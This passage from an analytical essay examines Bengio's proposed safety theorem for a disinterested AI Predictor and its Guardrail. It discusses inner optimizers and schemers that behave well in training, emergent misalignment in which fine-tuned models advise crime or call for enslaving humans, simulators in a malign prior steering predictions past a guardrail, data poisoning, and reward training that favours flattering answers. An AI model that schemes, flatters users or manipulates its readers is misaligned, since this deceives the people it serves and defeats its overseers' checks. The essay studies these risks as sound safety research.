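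These networks show that training can produce search and planning when they help with the task, so Bengio can't safely assume that a large Predictor would contain neither. But none of these networks was planning to affect what happened after people read its output.

### A bound on dangerous Predictors

The main safety result in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Theorem 5.26, is meant to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, whatever computation happens inside it. The paper doesn't try to rule out inner optimizers.

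The definition of "dangerous" covers a whole deployment. The designers choose a harmful event H and a limit A_safe. The posterior P_n then supplies the probability of H in two cases, one where the Scaffold deploys the Predictor Q behind its Guardrail and one where it withholds every answer. Q is dangerous if

logit P_n(H | Q deployed behind the Guardrail) − logit P_n(H | every answer withheld) > A_safe

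If A_safe is 1, a Predictor that raised the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.5% would count as dangerous, because the log-odds would rise by 1.61. The definition doesn't refer to goals, so it applies equally to a scheming inner optimizer and an unlucky pattern of mistakes.

Bengio and colleagues assume that the Guardrail would keep the total risk below A_safe if its estimates came from the exact posterior. That would be enough if training reached the exact posterior, but real training stops short of it, and the network might be dangerous at any point during training. The theorem is supposed to cover every training step.

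It groups Predictors by their loss J into narrow bands, so that each band contains Predictors about equally far from the posterior. Two quantities then set the bound:

- **R_shell** is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, when Predictors are weighted by how likely random initialization is to produce them.
- **C_bad** limits how much training can multiply that fraction. In every band and at every step, the dangerous fraction is at most C_bad times what it was at initialization.

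The theorem states that, at any step t,

P(the Predictor at step t is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

An invented example with two bands contains the whole proof.

| Loss band | Dangerous at initialization | Dangerous after training | Share of training runs in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 10% |
| Low | 3 in a million | 30 in a million | 90% |

R_shell is 3 in a million. Training doubles the dangerous fraction in the high band and multiplies it by ten in the low band, so C_bad is 10 and the bound is 30 in a million. The real probability is the average of the trained fractions, weighted by the share of runs in each band:

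0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 30 = 27.2 in a million

The general proof works the same way. No band's trained fraction can exceed C_bad × R_shell, so a weighted average of these fractions can't either.

Bengio and colleagues call their theorem "algebraic" once one grants the limit on enrichment, meaning that C_bad exists. The bound then depends on the size of C_bad and of the initial dangerous fraction. Requiring C_bad to be finite does little on its own, because if the dangerous fraction began at one in a trillion and C_bad were a trillion, the bound would be 1.

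They expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors. Training would concentrate on them only if danger happened to be linked to something training responds to, such as the slope of the loss. They expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would require many mistakes that fit together.

To give a sense of scale, they describe a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm to 100 healthy users might require the Guardrail to pass 100 dangerous replies to each of them, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is

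0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

They add that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction of Predictors that show the whole pattern.

A typical randomly initialized network probably couldn't carry out a complicated plan, because it has no useful abilities. But R_shell also covers the low-loss bands, which random initialization would almost never reach. The fraction in those bands describes what would happen if developers kept drawing random networks until one predicted as well as a trained network. An earlier critic of Scientist AI said that nobody thinks this procedure is safer than gradient descent. A network chosen this way could predict people very well, so incompetence would no longer rule out a complicated plan. Bengio and colleagues recognize that they need dangerous Predictors to be rare at every level of loss, and they offer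 a structural argument for this but no proof.

### One cause for ten thousand errors

Suppose that 1% of the Predictors in a band share a feature that makes them underestimate harm whenever a user sounds grateful for advice, and that users sound grateful in all 10,000 of the chatbot's dangerous exchanges. Each error then occurs in 1% of Predictors, as in the illustration, but the same 1% make all 10,000 errors. Even if the feature made each error only 99.99% likely, about 37% of the Predictors with the feature would make every one.

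An inner optimizer would be a shared cause of this kind. It could compute each of the 10,000 mistakes from its goal as needed, so it wouldn't have to store them separately. The independence calculation therefore leaves out the case that makes people worry about inner optimizers.

An appendix to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* replaces independence with a more careful geometric argument. For each band, it gives

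dangerous fraction after training ≤ exp( K + K_μ + ln N − d · Ψ )

K measures how well dangerous Predictors can be identified from the features that training responds to. K_μ measures how strongly initialization favours dangerous Predictors compared with a neutral baseline. N is the number of error patterns that could produce the harm. The reassurance comes from the last term, where d is the effective number of independent ways in which Predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ measures how unusual the dangerous patterns are per dimension.

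In the simplest version, a Predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space of d dimensions, only m of which matter for the harm. On average, those m dimensions contain a share m/d of the total squared error. If d is a million and m is 10,000, the average share is 1%. If danger requires a share of 2%, the last term alone limits the dangerous fraction to about 10^−850. But errors may move together so strongly that Predictors differ in only 100 independent ways, one of which matters. The average share is then still 1%, but the limit rises to 0.82, which is useless.

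Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the last term can collapse if harmful errors line up with directions in which networks can vary greatly with little change in the loss.

How much a shared feature raises the average loss depends on how often training questions trigger it. Suppose a Predictor assigns a 1% probability to harm when the posterior probability is 10%. Its expected log loss on that question rises by 0.14. If such questions make up a fifth of training, the average loss rises by 0.029, which developers might notice. If they make up 1%, it rises by 0.0014, which developers could easily miss among other errors. This is a good reason to give safety questions a minimum weight, as Bengio requires.

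A shared cause is also easier to correct than 10,000 unrelated mistakes, since every training question that triggers the feature creates pressure to weaken it. A feature that stays inactive throughout training is harder to correct. If it responded only to some peculiarity of real users' messages, training would create no such pressure.

### Emergent misalignment

Experiments on language models suggest that one small change can alter many answers. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for computer code, paired with answers with security flaws. Afterwards, the model's answers on subjects unrelated to code sometimes included malicious advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. The effect largely vanished when the training requests asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone wasn't responsible.

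Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and showed that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also causes it. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning could produce the effect too, though it gave the model only a score for each wrong answer. Wang and colleagues inferred that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the original model already contains a representation of it.

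They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. One, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

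In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on four models with public parameters. Fine-tuning on harmful advice produced misaligned answers at most 35% of the time. Strengthening a single feature in one of the models raised the rate to 62%. They chose candidate features whose descriptions suggested misalignment, and only a fifth of these worked. But randomly chosen features did almost nothing, averaging 0.2% or less in each of the three models for which they give figures.

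Their figures also show how misleading an independence calculation can be. In the 35% case, 84 of 240 answers were misaligned. No model they fine-tuned on good advice gave misaligned answers more than 0.42% of the time. If each answer independently had a 0.42% chance of being misaligned, the probability of getting exactly 84 would be about 10^−134. Yet fine-tuning on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical advice produced that many.

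Vetter and colleagues also cite work that produced emergent misalignment with rank-1 adapters, which are about the smallest change that fine-tuning can make to a table of parameters. For a 4,000-by-4,000 table, such an adapter has 8,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16 million in the table. Other work they cite found that fine-tuning on different subjects changes models along similar internal directions.

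*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes the explanation that a model's good behaviour in many areas depends on a few shared directions, so fine-tuning that reverses them in one area would damage behaviour everywhere. The results in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) fit this idea. Fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity in partly the same way for the narrow training prompts and unrelated test prompts.

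Zhang and colleagues also varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong examples at a similar or lower training loss. In that experiment, broad misalignment seemed to come with learning the narrow task, rather than affecting only a few of the models that learned it.

Some of the evidence doesn't point to one stable internal switch. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is much more brittle than earlier work suggested. Internal representations drifted back and forth during training whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, and some of the apparent misalignment may reflect quirks of the datasets and tests. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on stories and other human-written texts that strongly activated the harmful features didn't reliably cause misalignment,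 but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

### How far the comparison applies to a Predictor

None of these experiments involved a network that had learned to estimate a posterior, so applying them to Bengio's theorem is an extrapolation. They show that a simple change can be coordinated across many subjects. This weakens the inference from "this harm needs 10,000 errors" to "Predictors that cause it must be extraordinarily rare", but it doesn't show that such Predictors are common.

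The training signal was also quite different. Betley's team trained GPT-4o to produce insecure code, so producing it lowered the model's loss. In Bengio's design, a bad piece of medical advice would enter the dataset as a record that some source gave it. A Predictor that underestimated the danger of following the advice would have a higher loss, provided training included questions about that danger. The experiments therefore provide more evidence about how easily a network can represent a coordinated change than about whether posterior training would favour one, which is the question C_bad is meant to settle.

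Another difference is that GPT-4o answers in its own voice. A feature for a villainous character can change who seems to be speaking, and so change the answers on every subject. A Predictor would also need to represent villains to explain what they write, but activating that representation should only affect its estimates of what villains say and do. This protection only works if the Predictor distinguishes claims from facts. If it confused "people like this call the drug harmless" with "the drug is harmless", the same feature could lower its estimates of harm on many questions.

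The errors in the chatbot example would also have to be much more consistent. Even the 62% that Vetter and colleagues achieved leaves many acceptable answers, but in the example the Guardrail has to fail 10,000 times out of 10,000. Real harms might need fewer failures, and an inner optimizer could be more consistent than a persona.

Shared causes also seem easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code with about 200 benign examples, and benign data unrelated to alignment could also work. This is encouraging if a Predictor's training keeps testing its estimates of harm, but less so if the Predictor has a harmful feature that the training questions never activate.

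### Can counting show that danger is rare?

The sparsity premise is a counting argument, and AI safety researchers disagree about how much such arguments prove. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed whether training might produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well in training to gain power later. One reason to expect this is that many goals would give a capable AI a motive to behave well in training, while relatively few are the goals its developers want. Carlsmith gave some weight to a loose version of this argument but was wary of assuming that training is equally likely to produce each possible goal.

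Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that similar reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. Suppose a network has to learn a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for each setting of 20 switches. There are about a million settings, and the training data cover 1,000 of them. A vast number of rules fit the data but get about half of the other settings wrong, and only one rule gets them all right. If training were equally likely to pick any rule that fits the data, the network would do no better than chance on new settings. Real networks often do much better, so counting the possible rules is a poor guide to what training finds.

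Bengio and colleagues use a counting argument to claim that dangerous Predictors are rare among Predictors with the same loss. If counting possibilities can't show that schemers are likely, it can't by itself show that dangerous Predictors are unlikely.

The theorem avoids the crudest version of the mistake, which is to count every possible set of answers once. R_shell instead weights each Predictor by its probability at initialization, and C_bad allows for training making some Predictors more likely than others. But the weighting may not favour safe Predictors. If random initialization makes simple patterns more likely, as many researchers think, then "report a low risk whenever the user sounds grateful" could be far more probable than 10,000 unrelated errors. Someone would have to measure or derive the fraction, and nobody has yet done so for a realistic harm.

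### Trying to prove the sparsity premise wrong

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test their premise that R_shell is small. Developers would record the losses of many random initializations and independent training runs. They would then search narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors, concentrating on the bands where training tends to end. Finding many would refute the premise.

The method used to find a dangerous Predictor affects what we can conclude from it. An attacker who deliberately fine-tunes a Predictor until it is dangerous, while keeping its loss low, shows that such a Predictor exists but not that it is common. Ordinary training runs give a more representative sample of what developers would deploy, though a dangerous result could mean that either R_shell or C_bad is large. Estimating R_shell itself would require sampling low-loss networks according to their probability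 at initialization. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics, or using a noisy form of gradient descent that moves among networks with similar losses.

Finding no dangerous Predictor would prove much less. If 3,000 independent runs produced none, developers could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 trained Predictors would be dangerous. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million runs, which is infeasible for a large model. Bengio and colleagues accept that sampling can refute the premise but can't certify it without a structural argument.

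They suggest another test for K, the term that measures accidental links between danger and what training responds to. Among Predictors with similar losses, researchers would check whether gradients or other quantities available to the optimizer predict which ones show a proxy for dangerous behaviour. If these quantities predict it well, training could concentrate on dangerous Predictors even without rewarding harm.

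Work on emergent misalignment suggests an easier experiment. Researchers could train a small Predictor on contextualized data, strengthen its internal features one at a time, and see whether any feature lowers its estimates of harm across many unrelated questions while leaving its other answers accurate. Finding such a feature wouldn't show how often training activates it, but it would show that errors in the harm estimates can't be assumed to be independent.

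## Exact inference over hypotheses that contain agents

Exact inference would rule out a network with a harmful inner optimizer, because such a network has failed to match the posterior on the questions that matter. But even when inference is exact and nothing in the system plans, the goals of people or machines might still affect the answers, because the posterior averages over hypotheses about the world and some of those hypotheses contain such agents.

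### Weighting programs by their length

Solomonoff induction is an idealized method for predicting a sequence of symbols. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that print such sequences. A program b bits long starts with a weight of 2^−b, so each extra bit halves the weight. The method discards every program whose output disagrees with the data so far. It then gives each possible next symbol a probability equal to the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs printing that symbol next.

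Suppose the data are 0101 and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 13 bits long and prints 0101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 8/9.

No computer can carry out this method in full. A program's length also depends on the programming language, so the prior has many versions. But Bengio's prior also favours short descriptions, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* treats its causal models as programs.

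### Christiano's argument

In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the Solomonoff prior may be "malign", because some of the short programs it favours contain reasoners who would try to influence its predictions. Xu (2020) restated the argument with examples in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The argument depends on several premises.

**Short programs can produce intelligent life.** The Solomonoff prior does not penalize running time, so a short program can simulate a universe for billions of years. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. He estimates that the rule, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and an instruction for reading one cell would together take about 16 bytes, though he gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

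**Some of the inhabitants would have preferences and gain control of their surroundings.** Xu expects evolution to occur in many universes and beings with goals to expand their influence over time.

Agents inside a hypothesis could work out that someone is using their universe as a hypothesis. If their physics is simple, a short program can simulate their universe and print the state of some cell at regular intervals. Agents who control that cell can then determine what the program predicts.

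**Agents inside a hypothesis would have a reason to use their control over its predictions.** *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people who ask a predictor what someone will write after thinking alone in a sealed room for a year. If those people intend to act on the answer, anyone who could alter it would gain power over their world.

Agents inside a hypothesis could simulate our world, print exactly what we observe, and change the output only when somebody was about to rely on it. They would have to match our data exactly until then, because one wrong symbol would eliminate their program.

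**The reasoners' program would have to be short compared with others that fit the same data.** Xu argues that the reasoners could concentrate on the worlds where they have the best chance, ignoring those whose version of the prior makes their program long. He guesses this would let them focus on between one in a million and one in a billion of the worlds. Ignoring unimportant decisions might gain them another factor of 1,000. Together, these factors are worth about as much as shortening the program by 30 to 40 bits.

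Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and then turns malicious need not be longer than one that stays honest. The program would contain only the laws and starting state of a universe. The reasoners who arose there would think of the strategy themselves, so the program wouldn't need an instruction to turn malicious.

### Could the reasoners win enough weight?

If the best ordinary program for our data were 1,300 bits long and the reasoners' program were 1,280, the 20-bit difference would give the reasoners about a million times as much weight, and they would control the prediction almost completely. If their program were 1,320 bits long instead, they would have about a millionth of the weight and could be ignored. Xu's range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with reasoners spans nearly 8,000 bits, so his estimates can't settle which program is shorter. He describes the argument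 as closer to an existence claim, since a single universe with a short enough program would be sufficient.

Much depends on how much code a program needs to locate the observer. To predict what somebody types, an ordinary program must specify the laws of physics and the location of one keyboard in a vast universe. The reasoners' program must specify where to find an output they control. The simplest outputs to read may start before any intelligent life exists, so the reasoners may have to use a more complicated one. Xu reports Christiano's reply that the ordinary program also has to start reading at a particular place and time, so both programs need extra code for this.

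In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy goes further and argues that the reasoners' main advantage is that they can place a copy of the observer's view wherever their universe is easiest to read. She thinks the problem would affect any sufficiently powerful AI that favours simple explanations and whose hypotheses refer directly to its own inputs and outputs. Such an AI wouldn't have to simulate the other universe in detail, because it could reason about simulators in general terms. A commenter replied that it was hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind.

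Bengio's Predictor may be less exposed, because its hypotheses describe the world that statements are about and not just a stream of inputs. But they must account for the records in its dataset, and a program could do that by simulating whoever produced them.

Limits on computing time are another objection. The "speed prior" also penalizes a program by the logarithm of its running time. The penalty is about 20 bits for a million steps and about 100 bits for 10³⁰ steps. The extra 80 bits would reverse a 20-bit lead, but not a lead of several hundred bits. Xu allows that the penalty might help but thinks a universe whose inhabitants developed very quickly could still dominate.

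*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) objects that the argument requires a gap between the computing power needed to use a prior and that needed to understand it well enough to control it. The predictor has to run the reasoners' program as one hypothesis among many, so the reasoners have less computing power than the predictor. One reply to the post is that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same task differ greatly in efficiency. That is plausible when the predictor tries every program in turn, because this is extremely inefficient. It is less clear for a trained neural network, which doesn't list programs, although Christiano has applied roughly the same argument to the prior implicit in neural networks.

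The reasoners might also cancel each other out if many civilizations pushed the same prediction in different directions. Xu answers that the weights fall so steeply with length that one civilization might have most of the influence over any given decision.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) describes his earlier view that this would be good reasoning rather than an attack, since if the evidence makes it likely that we live in a simulation, we should take that seriously too. He has since changed his mind somewhat. A commenter on his post suggested that the problem may lie more in how an agent makes decisions, because the simulators have no reason to interfere if the agent refuses to do what they want.

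Wyeth's earlier view is a fair defence of the posterior as reasoning, but it doesn't make the answers safe to use. If we don't live in a simulation, an answer that suits imaginary simulators can still do damage in our world.

### Predicting another AI's output

A predictor can pass on an AI's goals even if no other universes are involved. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a large language model as a predictor of the text that its developers' data collection would pick up. A prompt is evidence that certain text exists. The model infers what sort of world would contain that text and predicts what comes next. If the most likely author is an AI with harmful goals, an accurate continuation is whatever that AI would write.

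Suppose someone asks for a paper, dated ten years from now, that solves a hard problem in chemistry. The model expects AI systems to write 10% of papers by then. It also expects 3% of AI-written papers to solve a problem this hard, compared with 0.1% of human-written ones. The probability that an AI wrote the requested paper is then

(0.1 × 0.03) / (0.1 × 0.03 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.77

If a third of those AI systems had harmful goals, about a quarter of the papers the model generated would imitate a harmful AI's work. Such a paper might recommend a process with a hidden danger. A harder request shifts more probability toward capable authors, whoever they are, just as asking which plans succeeded does.

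A model that imitates a malign AI can be dangerous even if it is less capable than that AI. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a person doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence, who shouldn't be trusted either. They suggest choosing prompts that make the model much more likely to predict text by a human author. They think such careful prompting is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models.

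A prompt can't stipulate who the author is, though. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a user can condition the model only on things that could appear in its data, such as a newspaper's name at the top of a page. Somebody could have faked the name, and even a recorded web address could be wrong.

### Where contextualized data would help

LawZero's contextualized data separate a source's claims from the facts. A user could therefore ask how likely a chemical process is to release a toxic gas, rather than request a paper about the process. A prediction that some AI would call the process safe would count only as evidence from a source of uncertain reliability.

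This protection depends on the Scaffold asking for the probability of a fact. If the Scaffold instead used the Predictor's next-word probabilities to write the chemistry paper, the paper would again reflect the predicted author's goals.

False information about sources is a harder problem. Suppose a compound has a 10% prior probability of being safe, and we have ten reports that it is. Each report is twice as likely to appear if the compound is safe. If ten people wrote them independently, the reports multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the probability to 99%. If one AI wrote a single report and published it under ten names, they multiply the odds by only 2, and the probability is 18%. An exact posterior would include both explanations, so it would depend on the probability assigned to a common author, which a record of ten names and dates wouldn't settle.

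Contextualization also treats direct measurements as facts. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a standard example in which a thief steals a diamond and puts a screen in front of the security camera, so the camera still shows the diamond in its vault. Such tampering could put false facts into the dataset. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* recommends checks on data quality and says contextualization should weaken data poisoning, but acknowledges that this doesn't rule out attacks that systematically affect the training data or the software that contextualizes them.

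### Would a malicious hypothesis set off the Guardrail?

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also answers the worry about malicious agents inside hypotheses. A posterior can contain models of such agents without being a malicious agent itself. If one of these models came to dominate the posterior, people could discover it by asking the Predictor to explain its data. The model would also assign a high probability to the agent's harms, so the Guardrail would withhold more answers.

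This is a good reply when the agent would act in the world where the Predictor's users live. If a misaligned AI is probably planning a cyberattack, an accurate posterior should assign a high probability to one. The reply works less well against Christiano's simulators, who also control what happens in their simulation. They could keep a simulated town safe after the release of an answer that would endanger the real town.

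Suppose the simulation hypothesis has 90% of the posterior and gives the town a 0.1% chance of harm. Ordinary physics has the other 10% and gives it a 30% chance. The average is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.03

If ordinary physics is correct, the posterior understates the risk by a factor of ten. The estimate of harm would not reveal the simulators, but asking the Predictor to explain its data might.

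### Listening to the most alarming plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a Guardrail that uses a cautious estimate of danger instead of the average across theories. If one of the theories is true and all of them fit the data equally well, the Guardrail can be certain of not underestimating the danger only by using the highest estimate any of them gives. When some theories are more plausible than others, it can ignore the very implausible ones.

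Suppose an AI proposes a hotter setting for a chemical reactor, and three theories describe how the reactor would behave.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of an explosion | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.70 | 1% | 0.0070 |
| Slightly unstable | 0.25 | 5% | 0.0125 |
| Runaway reaction | 0.05 | 60% | 0.0300 |

The products add up to an average risk of about 5%. If the operators allow anything below 10%, a Guardrail that uses the average approves the setting.

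Bengio and colleagues' first method picks the theory with the largest product of probability and estimated harm, then uses that theory's estimate of harm. Here it picks the runaway theory, so the Guardrail uses a risk of 60% and blocks the setting. Bengio and colleagues prove that, if the observations are independent draws from one fixed source, the estimate used will eventually be at least as high as the true theory's. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one, and another theory can then have a larger product only if its estimate of harm is higher. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

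Their second method allows the source of the data to change over time. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. The Guardrail then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories it has kept. The guarantee is

P(the true risk never exceeds that estimate) ≥ 1 − δ, provided α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

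The proof uses the fact that, under Bayesian updating, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior, with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound is greater than α, and no combined probability can exceed 1, so the true theory always stays in the set.

If the three reactor theories began with equal prior probabilities, a 90% guarantee would require α to be below 0.033. At α = 0.03, the runaway theory remains under consideration, and the Guardrail blocks the setting. At α = 0.1, the runaway theory is excluded, the highest remaining estimate is 5%, and the Guardrail approves the setting, but the guarantee would hold with a probability of less than 70%.

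Using the highest estimate also limits what Christiano's simulators could achieve. Their program couldn't lower the maximum while the true theory remained in the set, however much posterior weight the program had. The simulators could still raise the maximum and so block harmless actions.

The method can also keep two theories separate when no data have yet distinguished them. Under one, the "harm" variable means that harm occurred, and under the other it means that somebody recorded harm. They make identical predictions until the recording system fails. If α is small enough, the set will very probably contain both theories until that happens. If tampering with the records is harmful under the first theory, the Guardrail could block the first attempt to do so.

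### The price of caution

Bengio and colleagues tested these methods on a game in which a program chooses among ten actions for up to 25 rounds. Higher rewards are better, but a reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game. The program starts with 1,024 equally likely theories about how rewards depend on actions, so a 90% guarantee would require α to be below about 0.0001.

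With α close to 0, the second method rejected nearly every action, so the program rarely exploded but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and the program often exploded. With intermediate values, it performed about as well as a Guardrail that used the average. At high values of α, it also usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. In this game, the method didn't clearly improve on averaging unless the operators were willing to give up most of the reward.

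Both theorems assume that the true theory has a positive prior probability. If nobody had listed the runaway theory, the highest estimate for the reactor would be 5%, and no value of α would correct it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* makes a similar assumption and defends it by allowing programs of any length, which can express every known scientific model. But adding more theories leaves less prior probability for each one. If the true program were 1,000 bits long, its prior would be around 2^−1000, and α would have to be smaller still. The set would then contain a huge number of strange theories, any one of which could block an action.

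Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among their open problems, along with how to use theories that explain only part of the world. They also note that finding the most alarming plausible theory requires optimization while the system is running. This search is over beliefs, so it doesn't make the Guardrail goal-directed, but an incomplete search could miss that theory.

### When the exact posterior is unsafe

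The 2026 design returns to a single posterior that averages over its causal models. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* therefore depends on a neutral prior (one that favours no outcome of deployment) and on data that nobody has selected to produce such an outcome. It suggests that, under a broad prior, mechanisms that could sustain a difficult harm should occupy only a small part of the space of models. That doesn't answer Christiano, because his reasoners could start with a tiny share of the prior and still end up with most of the posterior if their program is shorter than its rivals that fit the same data.

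The proof that an exact posterior is consequence-invariant doesn't rule out the simulators' influence either, because it holds for any prior. If their program dominated the posterior, the training target would contain that influence even if training never rewarded consequences.

The paper also has to assume that the exact posterior would be safe behind the Guardrail, and it uses that same posterior to measure a deployment's risk. In the town example, the posterior would put the chance of harm at 3% when it was really 30%, so the deployment could pass the test because of the same error that made it dangerous. The paper acknowledges that its theorems don't show whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

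An inference program in this position would have an epistemic target and search only over hypotheses. No part of it would select an answer for its effect on readers, so it wouldn't be goal-directed in the sense used here. The simulators in its leading hypothesis would select answers for that effect. If readers began to react differently, the simulators would presumably change their output, and an exact posterior would reproduce the change. Someone who tested only the answers might reasonably conclude that the program was trying to manipulate its readers. The content of a hypothesis can therefore cause harm even when the system that computes the posterior isn't optimizing the world.

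## Language models trained to predict and then to achieve outcomes

Developers first train a language model to predict existing text, then train it to write answers or take actions that succeed. Comparing the same network before and after the second stage would, in principle, show what training for results adds to training for prediction. The comparison is difficult because the second stage mixes several kinds of training, and many studies only test networks that have already been through some of them.

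### One network, several targets

In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes a fixed body of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training scores these probabilities by log loss on the token that came next. Nobody acts on the predictions, so training can't select them for their effects. The target is epistemic, although it is accuracy about what people claim rather than about whether their claims are true.

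Developers usually continue with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same loss to example answers. Reinforcement learning follows, and Bengio describes three kinds of it in a September 2026 blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*

| Training | What lowers the loss or earns reward | Does an output's effect count? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predicting the next token of existing text | No |
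| Supervised fine-tuning | Predicting example answers | No |
| Reasoning | Reaching answers that can be checked | Only its effect on the checker |
| Agentic | Completing tasks with tools or people | Yes |
| Alignment | Winning the approval of raters, or of AI systems that predict raters | Yes |

Training for reasoning is the hardest to classify. For example, a program may run tests on code the network writes, and training then favours whatever makes the program report a pass. That is usually correct code, but incorrect code that produced a pass would get the same reward.

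### A reward whose optimum is a posterior

Plain reinforcement learning would push a language model to give the highest-reward answer every time, so developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model:

objective = E[ r(x) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here r(x) is the reward for answer x, π₀ is the pretrained model, π is the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best policy under this objective has the form of a posterior:

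π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

The pretrained model is the prior, the exponential of the reward acts as the likelihood, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a user asks whether her business plan is sound. The pretrained model gives a candid answer with probability 0.8 and a flattering one with probability 0.2. Based on raters' preferences, the candid answer gets a reward of 0 and the flattering one a reward of 2. With β = 1, the candid answer has a weight of 0.8 and the flattering one has a weight of 0.2 × e², or about 1.48.

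| Strength of the penalty (β) | Flattering answers at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 4 | 29% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 93% |
| No penalty | 100% |

The proof takes two lines. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x) = β ln( π*(x)/π₀(x) ) + β ln Z. Substituting that into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

objective = β ln Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

This is the identity that connects GFlowNets with entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, with a pretrained model added as the prior. The objective is therefore highest when π matches π*.

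*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for the whole sequence of states that an agent passes through. A model that answers a question writes every token of the answer, so in principle it can match the posterior exactly. But an agent that books flights doesn't write the airline's replies, so a posterior over whole sequences can favour lucky replies that the agent can't produce. The same problem made the losing bet look attractive in Levine's framework.

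Real training may also stop well short of the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that explicitly penalizing a model's distance from its starting point often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. It also cites a finding that the penalty increased the measured reward at a given distance but did not improve what the reward was supposed to measure.

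### When the evidence is approval

The posterior in the business-plan example answers a definite question. Imagine a reader who approves of every flattering answer and 13.5% of the candid ones. If someone draws answers from the pretrained model and keeps only those the reader approves, the flattering share is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.135) ≈ 0.65

So 65% is the probability that the pretrained model flattered the user, given that the reader approved. Approval replaces Levine's "success", and the calculation does not include the quality of the business plan.

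Someone judging the plan could also use approval as evidence, but they would have to compare how likely approval is if the plan is sound with how likely it is if the plan isn't. The formula for π* doesn't include this comparison. If a reader likes flattery equally in both cases, their approval is no evidence about the plan.

If readers came to prefer candid answers, so that the two rewards swapped, the optimal share of flattering answers would fall to 3%, although the plan would be no better or worse. The trained model is therefore goal-directed in the sense used here, at least through its training process, like the GFlowNet that wrote fundraising letters.

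For Korbak and colleagues, the Bayesian view separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it, so developers can tell a badly chosen target from a badly approximated one. It also connects training to methods that don't change the network's weights. For example, a company that wants a chatbot that never swears can discard any answer containing a swear word and draw another, which samples directly from the posterior.

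Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Without the penalty, it destroys the variety of the model's output, while a related method that isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning gets comparable results by minimizing a different divergence. This is a good argument about what keeps the text fluent and varied, but it doesn't address the main safety problem, which is that the reward still comes from people's reactions. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is a flawed proxy that a model can learn to exploit, and that raters often disagree. In two large projects they cite, pairs of raters agreed only 68% and 72% of the time.

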